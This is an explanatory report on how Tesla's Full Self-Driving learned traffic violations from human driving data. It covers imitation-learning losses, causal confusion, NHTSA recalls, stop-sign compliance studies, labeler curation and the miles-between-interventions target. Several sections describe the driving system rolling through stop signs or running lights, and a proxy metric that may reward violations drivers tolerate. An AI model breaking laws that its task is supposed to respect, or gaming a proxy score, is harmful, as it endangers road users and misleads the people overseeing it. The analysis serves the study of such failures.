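# Traffic violations in Tesla Full Self-Driving and what it learned from human drivers

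## How a driving system learns from recordings of people

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software. It steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways while the person behind the wheel supervises. Tesla sells it as "FSD (Supervised)", previously "FSD (Beta)". Since version 12, the software has learned to drive largely by imitating recordings of human drivers, and human drivers roll through stop signs, speed and cut in. FSD also breaks traffic laws. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, opened an investigation into reports of FSD running red lights and driving against traffic, covering an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. Determining whether such violations came from the people in the recordings or from somewhere else requires knowing how such a system learns.

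Engineers grade driving automation by level, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) adopts their definitions. At Level 2, a car can control steering and speed at the same time in some circumstances, but the human driver must stay engaged throughout. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within certain limits, and nobody has to be ready to take over. TechSpot puts FSD (Supervised) at Level 2 and Waymo, whose cars carry no human driver within mapped areas, at Level 4. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* section of Tesla's owner's manual also warns that the software does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened the October investigation, states that the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law even while FSD is steering. The driver is therefore responsible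 if FSD runs a red light, even though they may have had little warning.

### From written rules to recordings

Before version 12, Tesla's programmers wrote the rules of driving by hand. *Cars that learn from humans*, from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gives examples such as stopping at red lights and not crossing double-yellow lines into oncoming traffic. Version 12 removed most of these rules. Its release note describes "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*). When Musk demonstrated an early copy in August 2023, he said it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). City driving switched to the neural network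 first, and highway driving followed at the end of September 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

Imitation learning replaced the rules. It starts from a demonstration, a recording of a person driving. At each moment in the recording, the situation, written s, is the information the system has: the camera images, the car's speed, and the planned route. The action, written a, is what the driver did next. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, explained in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that FSD's network produces two numbers, the next steering and the next acceleration. A training program feeds the network s, compares its output with a, and adjusts the network slightly to bring the output closer to a. It repeats this for millions of moments.

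"Closer" needs a measure, which engineers call the loss: a single number that training tries to make as small as possible. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the standard form, an average over all N recorded pairs of the mismatch between the model's action and the person's. Where the action is a choice among distinct options, the usual mismatch is the cross-entropy:

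L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model assigns to action a in situation s. If the model gave probability 1 to what the person in fact did, that recording adds nothing to the loss. The smaller the probability, the more it adds. (Tesla describes its training only in outline, so this is the textbook formula and may differ from the company's own.)

### What the loss measures

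Suppose the training set holds 100 recordings of drivers reaching the same stop sign with a clear view, and 80 of them roll through while 20 stop. Under the formula, using natural logarithms, a model that gives rolling a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of about 0.50. A model that gives it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. A nearly law-abiding model, which gives rolling a probability of only 0.01, has a loss of about 3.69, more than seven times that of the first model.

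The average loss is always lowest when π matches the proportions of demonstrators who took each action. If p(a | s) is the share of demonstrators who took action a in situation s, the average loss in that situation is the sum of the entropy of p and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from p. The entropy measures how varied the demonstrators' actions were, and training cannot change it. The divergence measures the gap between π and p, and it is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal.

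None of these loss functions has a term for traffic law. If a state repealed its stop-sign rule, each model's loss on the same recordings would stay the same. Traffic law affects training only to the extent that the recorded drivers obeyed it. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about imitation learning in general, stating that an imitation objective measures agreement with demonstrations and contains no explicit check against codified rules.

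The car's behavior also depends on how its software chooses an action from the probabilities. If the software chooses at random, weighted by those probabilities, the car in the example rolls through four times in five. If it always chooses the most likely action, the car rolls through every time and so drives worse than the people it learned from.

Steering and acceleration are continuous quantities, so the usual loss is the squared error, the square of the difference between the model's output and the person's. Dagda and colleagues use it for throttle and steering in their own model. Predicting the average minimizes this loss. If the 80 rolling drivers cross the line at 5 mph and the other 20 are at 0, the mean loss for an output of v is 0.8(v − 5)² + 0.2v², which is lowest at v = 4. Including the 20 drivers who obeyed the law slows the model by 1 mph, so it crosses at 4 mph every time,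 a speed none of the hundred drivers chose.

Averaging can produce a violation that no driver committed. If half the drivers turn into the near lane and half into the far one, the average path runs along the line between the two lanes. Many newer models avoid this by predicting several possible paths with a probability for each, so their predictions again match the proportions in the recordings.

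Tesla's engineers had a reason to want a system without fixed rules. Isaacson describes a demonstration that Dhaval Shroff, who worked on the project, gave to Musk, in which a car drove around trash cans and fallen traffic cones, crossing lane lines where it had to. Elluswamy's example is a large puddle beside an empty oncoming lane, where most people would go around and a programmer would struggle to write down when that is acceptable. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post in which Elluswamy concludes from such cases that training on human data gives machines values aligned with human ones. This is persuasive for the puddle, but a driver who crosses the line out of impatience produces the same kind of recording, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two.

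### Four routes to a violation

A system that learns in this way can break a traffic law by copying people in the demonstrations who broke it in the same situation. The rolling stop is the obvious candidate, since few people stop completely at a stop sign. The training has worked as designed in such cases, because the loss is low when the car does what people do.

Curation, the choosing and grading of demonstrations before training, can keep violations in the training set or remove them. The network matches the proportions in that set, which may differ from those on the road. Tesla has workers grade its clips. If they threw out every rolling stop in the example above, the model with the lowest loss would be one that always stops fully. If they favored smooth and confident driving, they might discard the full stops instead. The model would then learn rolling stops from human drivers because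 the company had selected them as good examples.

Settings and training targets can also affect the car's behavior. FSD lets the driver choose a speed profile, which changes how fast and how assertively the car drives, so some speeding may result from that choice. Musk told the team to maximize the miles cars travel between interventions, when a driver takes over or corrects the system. This figure guided the engineers' work but is not strictly a training loss. Excessive caution can lower it by prompting drivers to intervene, but a violation they tolerate does not. Isaacson writes that on a test drive in April 2023, Musk intervened only by tapping the accelerator, for instance when the car was too deferential at a four-way stop.

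Reinforcement learning trains a system toward a target by rewarding and penalizing outcomes. Elluswamy mentioned it as a way to correct wrong actions. Here too, traffic law affects the training only if someone writes it into the reward.

The remaining possibility is a system error, where the car breaks a law that the people in its recordings obeyed. The network may misread a signal, the map may be wrong, or the car may act on a cue it should have ignored. Systems that learn by imitation are prone to a problem that Rahmani and colleagues call covariate shift. Recorded drivers mostly keep out of trouble, so few recordings begin with a car halfway across the center line. One small mistake can put the car in a situation for which it has no close example, and its next mistake is then likely to be larger.

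These cases can look identical from the sidewalk. A Tesla may creep over a stop line at 4 mph because it learned to from human drivers, because its graders preferred that behavior, because of a setting, or because it failed to detect the sign, and more than one of these may be true. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how often people do the same thing at the same spot or whether the behavior changes with the speed profile.

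### Learning the wrong cue

Causal confusion is an error peculiar to systems that learn from examples. The network learns a cue that accompanies the right action instead of what causes that action. This is easy to mistake for copying because the recordings do cause the error. The idea comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two imagined networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road through the windshield and also the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the network that sees the dashboard drives badly on the road. It has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking has begun. The other network cannot see the light, so it has to learn to brake for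 what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect in simple control tasks and video games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but added the demonstrator's previous action to the input for some of them. In the games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. In Pong, the networks with the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

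For driving, they cited earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who tested two versions of a network in a realistic video-game city. Only one version received the car's recent path. That version more closely matched recordings of human driving not used in training, but it drove worse. It covered less distance (145 against 269 on the study's measure) and had more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Results varied widely between runs, and Wang and colleagues did not attribute the difference to causal confusion, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

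This also explains why ordinary testing can miss the fault. In a new batch of recordings a human is still driving, so the brake light still comes on with braking and the false cue still gives the right answer. The cue fails only once the network's own actions determine what happens next. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the symptom as a low loss on recordings and poor performance in use. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines a common form of the fault, in which a network that receives the recent past learns to repeat its previous action. Because recordings alone cannot, in general, show which cue is the cause, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting it drive or by asking an expert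 what to do.

Tesla knows of the problem. In the keynote, Elluswamy gave the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. He said the difficulty is the volume of input, which is, as a rough illustration, about two billion units of camera and other data for every two units of output.

A network can run a red light even if every driver in its recordings waited for green. Suppose it has learned to set off when the cars beside it do. In nearly all recordings, those cars set off on green, so the network looks competent. But when the neighboring lane gets a green turn arrow, the car drives into the intersection on red.

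### From complaint to recall

Much of the public evidence about FSD's violations comes from NHTSA's files, and the agency's procedure affects what they contain. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how staff first review owners' complaints, manufacturers' data and press reports, and weigh how severe and frequent a hazard seems to be. If there is enough evidence, they open a preliminary evaluation and send the manufacturer a request for information. An engineering analysis, with further testing, may follow. If the agency finds enough evidence of a defect and the manufacturer has not acted, it can send a letter requesting a recall and eventually order one. Most cases end earlier, because the manufacturer recalls the vehicles itself or the evidence falls short. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target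 times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis, and says that no set number of complaints triggers an investigation.

NHTSA also receives crash reports from manufacturers under its Standing General Order. A manufacturer must report a crash within five days of learning of it if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, deployed an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) kept these criteria in May 2026. A Tesla that runs a red light without hitting anything therefore produces no such report, and NHTSA learns of it only if the driver complains or a journalist writes about it.

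The final legal test is whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In the FSD case, NHTSA is looking in particular at whether drivers have time to supervise when the car maneuvers unexpectedly. A maneuver can pose such a risk whether the network copied it from people or produced it by mistake.

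## Rolling stops: first programmed, then learned

FSD has rolled through stop signs under two different designs. In the first, years before version 12, Tesla's programmers wrote the behavior by hand. When Tesla recalled the cars, it had to describe the defect to NHTSA, and its description in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) states exactly when the car would roll.

### A rolling stop written in code

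On October 20, 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function to the small group of owners then testing FSD Beta. It let a car pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign, at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph if seven conditions were met. The driver had to have enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with sufficient visibility, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The system also had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

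Motor Authority reported that drivers got the function by selecting the "Assertive" profile instead of "Chill" or "Average". The violation therefore came from a decision by Tesla and a setting the driver chose. The threshold also looks like something a programmer chose, since 5.6 mph is 2.5 meters per second, a round number.

Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on January 20 to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 cars, which Tesla planned to update over the air from early February. Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that later FSD Beta releases would not contain the function. The company knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. Musk replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), although Tesla acknowledged in its filing that entering an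 all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of collision.

Some owners preferred the rolling stops. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports interviews with Tesla users. One said that full stops made the drive less natural, and another had begun using FSD Beta less because the car sat at stop signs for so long. A third often took over at busy intersections because the car hesitated. Takeovers like these reduce the miles between interventions, the figure that Musk told the team to maximize.

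### The 2023 recall

Disabling the function did not settle the matter of stop signs. On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about FSD Beta in four kinds of road situation and asked for a recall. The recall that followed covered 362,758 vehicles, every car that had FSD Beta or was about to receive it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla listed the four behaviors:

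- driving or turning through certain intersections on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for some time;
- the length of time the car stood still at certain stop signs, particularly when the intersection was clear;
- adjusting speed in certain variable speed zones, depending on the signs the car detected and the speed offset the driver had set;
- changing out of certain turn-only lanes in order to continue straight.

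The second item is oddly worded and could describe a car that waits too long. Fortune (2023), drawing on NHTSA's notice, reports more plainly that the car did not come to a complete stop. Tesla and NHTSA also described the offense differently. Tesla wrote that the car could infringe "local traffic laws or customs", while NHTSA, as quoted by Michigan Public (2023), blamed "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws" and judged the risk unreasonable.

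Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but recalled the cars. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. The remedy was an update to "improve" how FSD Beta handled the four situations. Tesla left the field for the defect's cause blank, so the filing does not establish whether the stop-sign problem came from a leftover rule, poor detection or something else. End-to-end imitation was not the cause, because Tesla had not yet released a version that drove that way.

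FSD Beta could also miss a stop sign altogether. The Autopian describes a public test with Dan O'Dowd, a critic of the software, and Ross Gerber, a Tesla investor, in which the car went through a stop sign and into the intersection at about 35 mph. Drivers who roll a stop sign slow down first, and Tesla's rolling-stop function had never allowed more than 5.6 mph. The system most likely made an error, probably by failing to detect the sign or to act on it.

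### Version 12 at a stop sign

With version 12, Tesla no longer had a function for rolling stops that it could disable. According to Kothari's description of Musk's livestreamed drive in August 2023, the Model S slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted stop marking without halting. Musk let it continue, though he took over when the car almost ran a red light on the same drive. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

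This is the best candidate for a stop-sign violation copied from human drivers. Tesla had not programmed the car to roll through stop signs, but by Tesla's own count the drivers in its data almost always did, and the car rolled through this one. It slowed for the sign, so it probably hadn't missed it. However, this was one stop sign on one drive in unreleased software, and Tesla had apparently already tried to train the behavior away.

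The 0.5% figure is ambiguous. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first said barely 5%, and that the other voice in the car then corrected this to 0.5% of drivers who come to a complete zero "at all stop signs". That could mean that 0.5% of approaches to a stop sign end in a full stop, which is the figure that matters for training. It could also mean that 0.5% of drivers stop fully every time, which is a much weaker claim. A driver who stops fully at 77% of signs, independently each time, has only about a 0.5% chance of doing so at twenty signs in a row (0.77²⁰ ≈ 0.005).

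### How many people stop

Researchers have counted stops at stop signs since at least the 1960s. *Stop Sign Compliance*, on an Arizona cycling-law website, collects many of the results, including those from Feest's 1968 California study, *Compliance with Legal Regulations*. More recent figures come from NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, for which reporters filmed five intersections, and from a New Zealand study described in Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior*. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a study of diabetes and driving, used recorders in the participants' own cars.

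| Count | Setting | What counted as stopping | Share who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinkaus (1997) | Four residential T-intersections | Full stop | 1% |
| Lebbon and colleagues (2007) | Stops not forced by traffic | Full stop | 4.6% |
| Gwinnett County, Georgia (1997) | All-way stops | Complete stop | 7.4% |
| Feest | California, no cross traffic | Full stop, as state law requires | 15% |
| Scoop | New Zealand, no obvious conflicting traffic | Stop | 17% |
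| Portland, Oregon (2006–07) | City count of motorists | Complete stop | 22% |
| NBC Connecticut | Five intersections, over 2,300 vehicles | Full stop | 24% |
| McKelvie (1986) | Stops not forced by traffic | Stationary for two seconds | 24.1% |
| *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* | 3,004 recorded approaches | Stationary for at least two seconds | 38% |

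None of these counts is as low as 0.5%. Trinkaus's comes closest, and Overdrive reports that full stops at the same intersections fell from 37% to 1% over 17 years. But those signs were a special case because, according to the roundup, the authorities had put them up to discourage speeding and through traffic, and drivers tend to ignore signs with no obvious purpose at the intersection itself.

Drivers are much more likely to stop when there is other traffic. In the New Zealand study, 17% of drivers stopped when the way looked clear, compared with 68% when another vehicle was obviously in conflict. McKelvie also found that most drivers stopped when another vehicle was nearby and only slowed when the road seemed empty. Tesla's programmers wrote much the same behavior into their rolling-stop function, but with a speed cap that many human drivers exceed. Of the drivers Feest watched, 58% rolled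 through at 2 to 10 mph and 22% at 10 to 20 mph.

The definition of a stop also affects the results, though less predictably. The two studies that required two seconds at rest found the highest shares, so a strict definition doesn't necessarily produce a low number. SFMTA's *Standard Operating Procedure Stop Sign Compliance* (2018), the counting rules of San Francisco's transport agency, requires only a complete stop before the driver continues. An observer on the sidewalk can hardly tell 0 mph from 1 mph, and one traffic-engineering worksheet counts anything up to 3 mph separately as "practically stopped". A Tesla can measure its own speed far more precisely, so the company may have classed many approaches as rolling stops that a person would have marked as full stops. This might explain part of the gap between 0.5% and the figures in the table.

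The roadside figures are not biased in drivers' favor, either. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* comes from a cycling group and a company that promotes automated traffic enforcement, both of which have reason to look for violations. At its 37 stop-sign sites, nearly half of drivers treated the stop sign as a yield sign, a high share but far below 99.5%.

Elluswamy was therefore right that most people roll when the road is clear. No independent evidence supports the exact figure of 0.5%, and a figure between 1% and 24% fits the published counts for a clear road better.

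### The arithmetic of rare full stops

How hard is it to train a car to stop when almost nobody in the recordings does? Suppose that Tesla has a million clips, each showing one driver approaching a stop sign on a clear road, and that 0.5% of them show a full stop. That makes 5,000 full stops and 995,000 rolling stops. Suppose also that the trained network matches the proportions in its training set and that the car chooses at random according to the network's probabilities. (Tesla has not published its clip counts or its method, so these are assumptions made for the sake of the arithmetic.)

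Plain imitation then produces a car that stops fully about 0.5% of the time. Throwing out 90% of the 995,000 rolling clips leaves 99,500 of them beside the 5,000 full stops, which raises the share of full stops to only 5,000 ÷ 104,500, or 4.8%. Throwing out 99% raises it to about 33%. For the car to stop fully 95% of the time, Tesla could keep only 263 of the rolling clips.

The alternative is to keep every clip and count the full stops more heavily. If p is the share of full stops in the recordings and each one counts w times, the share that the network learns is

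q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

which rearranges to

w = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − p) / p]

With q at 0.95 and p at 0.005, w is 19 × 199 = 3,781. Each full stop has to count about 3,800 times.

The weight depends heavily on p. It would be 394 if 4.6% of clips showed a full stop, as in the study by Lebbon and colleagues, 108 at Feest's 15%, and 60 at the 24% that NBC Connecticut counted. If Tesla's 0.5% was the share of drivers who always stop, rather than the share of approaches with a full stop, the problem would be much easier than the first calculation suggests.

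The result also depends on how the car turns probabilities into actions. A car that always takes the most likely action would roll every time until w passes 199, when full stops make up more than half of the weighted data, and would stop every time after that. A network that predicts a single average speed does worse. If rolling drivers cross the line at 5 mph, weighting the full stops to 95% of the data still leaves a predicted speed of 0.25 mph, which is not legally a stop.

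Large weights can also cause a problem. Those 5,000 clips would supply 95% of what the network learns about stop signs, including anything else the clips have in common. Many people stop only because someone is crossing in front of them. If such clips slipped into the heavily weighted set, the network could learn to stop when someone is crossing but still roll when the road is empty, which would be another case of causal confusion.

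Tesla could avoid the heaviest weights by recording new demonstrations from drivers told to stop, by rewarding full stops in reinforcement learning, or by putting a written rule back into the software. The phrase "artificially trained" would cover at least the first two. Whichever method Tesla used, the correction had to be deliberate and large, because training on the recordings alone would have produced rolling stops.

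### Stop signs in recent versions

The most detailed recent figures come from Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety evidence for European approval of FSD (Supervised). It includes tests on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025, in which Tesla's test drivers scored how the car handled situations such as stop signs, traffic lights and crosswalks. At stop signs, the car had to detect the sign, stop completely and yield. It passed 2,516 of 2,707 tests, or 92.9%, the second-lowest rate among the 24 kinds of situation. Only the rate for avoiding bus lanes was lower, by a tenth of a percentage point. The car passed 97.5% of the traffic-light tests and 99.2% of the intersection tests.

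A test counted as a failure if the safety driver took over because they judged it necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. The 191 failures at stop signs may therefore include rolling stops, missed signs and failures to yield, in unknown proportions. A pass was supposed to mean that the car had obeyed the law, but in practice it meant that the driver had not intervened, and a driver might have allowed a very slow roll. The 2,707 tests also probably involved no more than a few dozen different signs, because Tesla made 611 runs over the same six routes and met an average of 4.4 stop signs per run.

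Even so, 93% is far above 0.5%, so unless the test drivers routinely let rolling stops pass, the network they tested no longer copied the typical driver in Tesla's 2023 data. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same document, where Tesla describes good handling of "traffic rules and signals" as a natural, emergent result of learning from safe, high-quality human driving. By Tesla's own figure, full stops could emerge from human driving only after heavy selection or correction.

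There is less evidence from American roads, partly because NHTSA's crash reports leave out rolling stops that don't cause a crash. Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, states that current FSD comes to a full stop and sometimes stops twice, once at the line and again after creeping forward for a better view. That agrees with the European results, but the post only summarizes owners' impressions and gives no counts.

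### The Buena Vista crash

On July 6, 2025, a 2019 Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, died, and the four people in the Tesla went to the hospital with moderate injuries. Local reports did not mention driver assistance. In September 2026, Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The match looks sound because the township, model and month agree, the times are three minutes apart, and Tesla reported no other fatal crash there that month.

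Tesla marked the car's driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", but the reporting window is 30 seconds, so the driver may have taken over before the collision. Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was supposed to operate on that road, so nobody outside the company and the investigation can tell whether the car was running FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system.

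Electrek thinks FSD is more likely than Autopilot, because handling stop signs is an FSD task and basic Autopilot does not respond to them. But a system that ignores stop signs would be expected to drive through them, and the same article mentions earlier crashes in which Autopilot did so. Tesla also has a separate feature, Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, so a Tesla can react to a stop sign without FSD's city driving. In the field tests in *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025), this feature stopped the car at the line and waited for the driver's permission to go.

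The report also gives a pre-crash speed of 4 mph, which would fit a rolling stop but is hard to reconcile with a fatal impact and deployed airbags. Electrek suggests that this speed was recorded at some moment before the collision. It also says, in what it calls speculation, that the driver may have pressed the accelerator by mistake.

There is no evidence that the car copied this behavior from human drivers. The software version would show whether a network trained by imitation could have been driving. Investigators would then need the car's recordings to see whether it detected the sign and slowed for it, and what the driver did with the pedals. Tesla told NHTSA that it has such data. The police investigation was still open when the article appeared.

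## How Tesla says it picks good drivers to learn from

In *Cars that learn from humans*, Isaacson asks whether a network trained on people would drive only as well as the average person. Tesla's Dhaval Shroff says it would not, because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". In early 2023, when the software that became version 12 was still a prototype, labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched video from customers' cars and graded what the drivers did. Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the clips that met this standard.

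By then the team had analyzed 10 million frames of video. It had found that the network worked poorly until it had trained on at least a million clips, and started getting really good after 1.5 million. These counts are hard to reconcile, since 10 million frames across 1.5 million clips is fewer than seven frames per clip, less than a second of ordinary video. Perhaps the engineers kept only a few frames from each clip, or the collection grew quickly between the two counts.

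At that scale, people could plausibly have graded every clip by hand. If a labeler needs a minute per clip, 1.5 million clips take 25,000 hours, about a year's work for 12 or 13 people. If labelers rejected nine out of ten clips, they would have to watch 15 million, which would take about 125 people a year.

According to Shroff, Tesla chose examples by how well someone handled a particular situation, not by how they drove in general. A driver who tailgated all week could still provide an excellent example of a left turn.

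### What a good grade can hide

A driver can handle a situation well and still break the law. Neither Shroff nor Musk mentions traffic law when describing the grades, and Tesla has not published its grading instructions, so outsiders can only infer how labelers treated violations. In the Uber comparison, passengers award the stars, and they notice hard braking, near misses and slow trips. They may not lower a driver's rating for rolling through an empty all-way stop at 4 mph, and may even think it smoother driving than an abrupt stop. A labeler applying the same standard could give the rolling stop a high grade.

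How much the grading changes the car's behavior depends on how differently labelers treat lawful and unlawful clips. Let p be the share of full stops among the ungraded clips, a the fraction of full stops that labelers accept, and b the fraction of rolling stops that they accept. The share of full stops in the training set is then

q = ap / [ap + b(1 − p)]

For a given p, only the ratio a/b matters, and it plays the same role as the weight w in the earlier stop-sign arithmetic. Of 100 clips, 80 again show rolling stops and 20 show full stops. If labelers reject half of each kind, say for drifting within the lane, they keep 40 and 10. Full stops still make up 20%, so the grading improves the steering but doesn't change the stop-sign behavior. Labelers who like smoothness might accept half of the rolling stops but only a quarter of the full ones, which would cut the share of full stops to 5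 in 45, or 11%. To raise that share to 83%, they would have to accept every full stop and reject 19 of every 20 rolling stops.

Musk said in August 2023 that Tesla had artificially trained the car to obey stop signs. The labelers had probably been accepting many rolling stops, because Tesla would have had little to correct if they had already been rejecting them.

The filter should work much better against violations that also look like bad driving, because few labelers would give top marks to someone who ran a red light into cross traffic. But Tesla can't have wanted labelers to reject everything illegal, because it was looking for examples like a driver crossing a lane line to get around debris, as the car did in Shroff's demonstration.

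### Miles between interventions

Musk wanted miles between interventions, the team's target figure, on the first slide at every meeting, and told the engineers to treat it like a video-game score. The engineers installed 85-inch monitors that displayed it in real time. When one type of intervention kept recurring, such as drivers grabbing the wheel during a merge, they worked on both the rules and the network to fix it, and banged a gong when they succeeded.

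The engineers were therefore working on whatever made drivers intervene. Tesla has not said that this favors violations that drivers tolerate, but it follows from how the figure is defined. A made-up example illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose a car meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles, and drivers intervene 20 times for unrelated reasons. Suppose they also intervene at 10% of full stops, out of impatience, but at only 2% of rolling stops. A car that always stops fully would then have 70 interventions, or one every 14 miles, while a car that always rolls through would have 30, or one every 33 miles. The second car would score more than twice as well, despite breaking the law at every stop sign.

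Rolling through a stop sign raises the score if drivers correct full stops more often than rolling ones. Some evidence suggests they do, including Musk's tap on the accelerator at the four-way stop. Another example comes from an owner who commented on a post by the blogger Greenspun, apparently before version 12 reached customers. The owner wrote that FSD often drove like a nearsighted 75-year-old and would not take gaps the owner knew were big enough. The owner had lost patience and often intervened at unprotected left turns and right turns on red.

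The same owner also mentioned intervening when the car was going to turn right at a "no right on red" sign, so drivers don't let every violation pass. The target should work best against violations that frighten people, since most drivers will brake if they see the car heading into a red light. Its bias also depends on what Tesla counted as an intervention. Isaacson describes Musk's taps on the accelerator as interventions, but a tap does not switch FSD off, and Tesla has not said whether its monitors included them. If Tesla counted only full takeovers, the count would have missed some of the drivers' impatience.

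### What labelers told Business Insider

In September 2024, Business Insider published a less flattering account of the labeling, based on interviews with 17 current and former workers. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* (2024) quotes the passage on traffic law, in which seven workers said Tesla sometimes seemed relaxed about road rules. Some said that Tesla had them disregard signs prohibiting U-turns or turns on red, so their work did not teach the car to follow those signs. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality" and thought Tesla wanted the car to "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules".

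Another worker, quoted in *Tesla insider says working for Elon Musk's Autopilot-training team is like being part of 'dystopian company'*, said the instructions made the labelers uncomfortable. Managers sometimes heard their objections, but at other times told them roughly to "mind your business and your pay grade". Tesla did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, and had not responded to the British site Driving.co.uk by the time the site published its article.

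It is unclear how far these accounts contradict Shroff. Several people described the same two signs, so a misunderstanding by one labeler is unlikely. But the former worker who explained the policy was guessing at its purpose ("I think the idea is"). There could also be a harmless explanation, such as another team handling those signs or the car getting the restriction from a map. If so, nobody seems to have told the labelers who complained. The quoted accounts also give no dates, so some of the former workers may have been describing the older software, which used hand-written rules.

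Working conditions may have made it harder for labelers to judge whether the driving in a clip was legal. According to *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024), a labeler could get clips from any number of countries in a single workflow and had to know each country's road rules. Jalopnik's extract describes software that set how long workers should spend on each clip, and poor reviews for those who consistently took longer.

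Business Insider had also reported in July 2024 that labelers were told to prioritize some drivers' problems. According to the summary in InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*, these were flaws experienced by Musk and by people who post videos of their Teslas driving hands-free. This would tilt the corrections toward the roads those people use and the faults they mind, which could make the cars more or less likely to obey the law. If a widely watched video showed a Tesla running a red light, Tesla would presumably fix the problem quickly, but it might not fix a rolling stop that neither Musk nor the audience objected to.

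### What the car learns from an ignored sign

The effect of a labeler ignoring a sign depends on the task. Sometimes labelers mark what is in the picture. One former employee quoted by InsideEVs described spending months on lane lines and curbs alone. Labelers also grade the driver's behavior, as in Isaacson's account.

For the older software, people labeled objects in images to teach the car to recognize them, and programmers wrote rules for how the car should respond. If labelers left "No Turn on Red" signs unmarked, and no map supplied the restriction, the car would follow its usual rule for right turns and turn illegally, even if every human driver had waited there. Tesla's choice of what to label would have caused that system error.

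A missing mark matters less in version 12 and later, because the network receives the whole picture, including the sign. If drivers in the clips wait at the sign, the network can learn to wait too. But the sign is a small detail in an enormous input, and the network may never connect it with waiting. Elluswamy (2025) said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that the network can also be given the task of identifying traffic signs and other objects, which can help it find the right action. If labelers skip a type of sign, the network may get less of that help.

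The cost of overlooking the sign could be high. Suppose that one red light in ten has a "No Turn on Red" sign, and that drivers who want to turn right do so on red at 90% of ordinary lights and 20% of those with the sign. A network that uses the sign will copy both rates. A network that overlooks it, and cannot tell the intersections apart in any other way, will learn a single rate for all red lights:

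0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%

It would then turn against the sign about four times as often as the people it learned from.

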